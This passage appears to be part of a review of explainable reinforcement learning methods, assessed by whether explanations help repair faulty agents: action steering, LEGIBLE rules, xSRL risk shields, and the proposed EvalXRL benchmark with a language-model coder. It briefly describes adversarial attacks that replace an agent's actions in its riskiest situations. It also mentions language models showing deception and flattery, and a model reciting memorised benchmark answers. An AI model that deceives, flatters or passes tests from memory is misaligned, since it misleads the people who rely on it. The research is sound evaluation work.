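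Out of 1,000 actions, about 326 would be invented and 674 valid. Steering would correct about 277 of the invented actions and spoil about 47 of the valid ones, leaving about 96 invalid actions instead of 326. This is a large improvement, but the researchers still could not say why the model invents actions. They tried to find the responsible parts of the network and adjust them directly, but the best of these edits corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones, a net gain of about 13 actions in 1,000.

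Steering lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the same options as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format. The direction evidently depended partly on how the options were formatted. A developer who saw only the 85% figure might have released an agent whose repair would fail after a small change to its instructions. Repair is therefore a strict test only if someone also checks that the repair still works after such changes.

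This fault also has an obvious fix that doesn't use explanations. A program could check whether each action is on the list and, if it isn't, ask the model to choose again. A developer would have little reason to use steering unless it worked better than this check. Neither method would necessarily help the agent find the car, because an action can be on the list without being a sensible next step.

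### Extending rules that an agent has only half learned

For conventional reinforcement-learning agents, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, tried to turn an explanation directly into a repair. Their method, LEGIBLE, relies on the fact that an agent may behave sensibly in one situation but not in its mirror image. One Pacman agent had learned not to go north when there was a wall to the north and no food there. It had not fully learned the same lesson for the other three directions, so it sometimes wasted a move by walking into a wall. The method has four steps:

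1. Record the agent's play and extract simple rules about what it does and avoids.
2. Extend each rule to related situations, using symmetries that a person has supplied.
3. Make the agent obey the extended rules, and keep those that significantly raise its reward.
4. Combine the useful rules and apply them whenever the agent plays.

The network itself never changes. The table's second column shows the agent's original reward on five simulated driving tasks, and the third shows the result of training agents for twice as long instead.

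| Driving task | Original agent | Twice the training | Original agent with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Highway, faster version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |

Tappler and colleagues report their largest improvement, 273%, on the faster highway task, although the average rewards in the table would give about 303%. In six versions of Pacman, the rules raised the reward by 20–52%, while extra training made little difference. That comparison makes the result more convincing, and few other explanation methods have led to repairs this large.

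How much the explanation contributed is less clear. As a control, the researchers tested random rules that resembled the extracted ones in length and content but did not follow the symmetries. In Pacman, the random rules rarely raised the reward. But in three of the five driving tasks, including both highway tasks, they raised it more often than the extended rules did. On the faster highway task, 20% of the sets of random rules helped, compared with 12% of the extended ones. The researchers didn't combine the successful random rules into a repaired agent, so such rules might have matched the study's largest improvement without any understanding of what the agent had learned.

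LEGIBLE is also better suited to fixing incompetence than to fixing wrong goals. It keeps a rule only if the rule raises the reward in the environments where the researchers test it. The CoinRun agents already reached the coin on their training levels, so a rule that sent them to the coin instead of the wall would have barely raised their reward there.

### Predicting danger and overriding the agent

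The hope that safety could be a product of explainability came from Shefin and colleagues, who tested it with agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their method, xSRL, trains two extra networks for each agent. One estimates the reward still to come, and the other estimates the risk of a collision:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\,c(s_{t'},a_{t'})\right]$$

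Here $c$ is the cost of breaking a safety rule, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor. The method produces a diagram that groups similar situations, shows the agent's actions as arrows, and labels each group with the two estimates.

The researchers used the diagram to find the riskiest situations and attacked the agent there, replacing its actions with harmful ones. When they did this in half of those situations, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. They then added a shield that replaces any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold with an action from a second policy, trained only for safety. The shield made the agent much safer under the same attack.

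The repair works, but it is not good evidence that explanations make agents safer. The shield needs only the risk estimate and a safe policy taken from earlier work, so nobody has to look at the diagram. The researchers also imposed the fault themselves, by overriding the agent's choices, so they did not discover that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal. Comparing their attack with one on the same number of randomly chosen situations would show how much the diagram contributed.

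The diagrams were not very faithful either. They predicted 63.4% of the original agent's actions, but only 32–34% of the actions of the three agents with safety measures. The error in estimated risk is below 33.5% according to the paper's introduction, but ranges from 33.2% to 62.8% in its detailed results.

In one study, 270 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation and tried to choose the safer of two agents. The table shows how many chose correctly for each safety measure.

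| Safety measure | Risk and reward estimates | Diagram | Diagram with estimates (xSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40.0% | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| RRL-MF | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| SQRL | 76.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

The full method did no better overall than the diagram alone. Shefin and colleagues report no group without an explanation. This matters because everyone had already seen videos of an agent failing under attack and of a protected agent succeeding, and many of them could probably have chosen correctly from those videos.

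### A proposed test that scores the repair

Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would compare explanation methods under equal conditions, with repair as the goal. So far they have published only the design and their hypotheses, and they leave the first trial to a later paper.

In the design, a language model acts as the developer, or coder. It receives a broken agent, the source code and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. This lets it form an idea about the fault, test the idea and try again. It can also retrain the agent before it submits a repair. A separate program, which the coder cannot alter, then measures the agent's performance $P$:

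$$\text{repair score}=\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{sound}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

The main score is clipped to between 0 and 1, but the researchers will also report the unclipped score, since a bad explanation could leave the agent worse than it was.

Interpreting the scores requires two controls, one coder that gets no explanation method and another that gets a plain description of the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broken agent earns 20 points and a sound one 100. Without an explanation, the coder repairs the agent to 60 points, for a score of 0.5. With saliency maps it reaches 68 points, or 0.6, and when told the fault it reaches 92, or 0.9. The maps therefore add only 0.1, a quarter of the gap between the two controls. Even the coder that was told the fault scored below 1, which would show that part of the difficulty lies in making the repair.

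The planned faults cover the treasure grid, data-centre cooling and traffic-light control. In the data centre, a temperature sensor might read 5°C too high, or an agent trained on summer weather might have to work in winter. Seven of the nine candidate faults are changes to the code or its settings, so a capable coder may spot some of them just by reading the source. The control condition, which has no explanation, would show whether this happens.

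Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make the coder significantly worse at repairing at least one fault. They expect this to happen when an explanation reports something true that isn't the cause of the fault. The distracted investigators in AuditBench make this plausible. So does ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark in which, as Rachum and colleagues note, no explanation method helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than it could without an explanation.

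### Whether a coding model can stand in for a developer

A coding model is much cheaper than a human developer and can attempt the same repair many times. Language models also do a growing share of real debugging, so it would be useful to know which explanations help them, regardless of which ones help people. They may well be capable of the repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that models could devise training methods and data that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. However, public tests already measured many of these failures, so the models did not have to discover what was wrong.

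The comparison with people is weaker. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method may help a model without helping a person, but they think a method that fails with a model will probably fail with people too, because models read so literally. They therefore see the benchmark as a filter, but it could discard methods that are useful to people. In the Pacman study, short videos helped people identify the agents' goals more than any other explanation did, and a coding model might learn little from a video. The investigator in AuditBench also ignored a useful tool in most of its audits, which a trained person might not have done. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may need less help to use their tools, so a method's score could depend on which model is the coder.

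A model may also have already memorized the answer. Rachum and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.1 could recite from memory which parts of a much-studied network perform a particular task. A coder with such recall might repair a familiar fault without help from the explanation. Rachum and colleagues plan to check for this by describing each agent's symptoms to a coder that has not yet seen the agent, and by inventing combinations of faults that no published work describes.

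To find out how far the results apply to people, they suggest interviewing about 12 experienced programmers and comparing their judgements of the explanations with the coder's. The programmers would not repair any agents, because a repair might fail because of their programming skills rather than the explanation. The comparison would show whether people and models find the same explanations informative, but not whether a person could use one to fix an agent.
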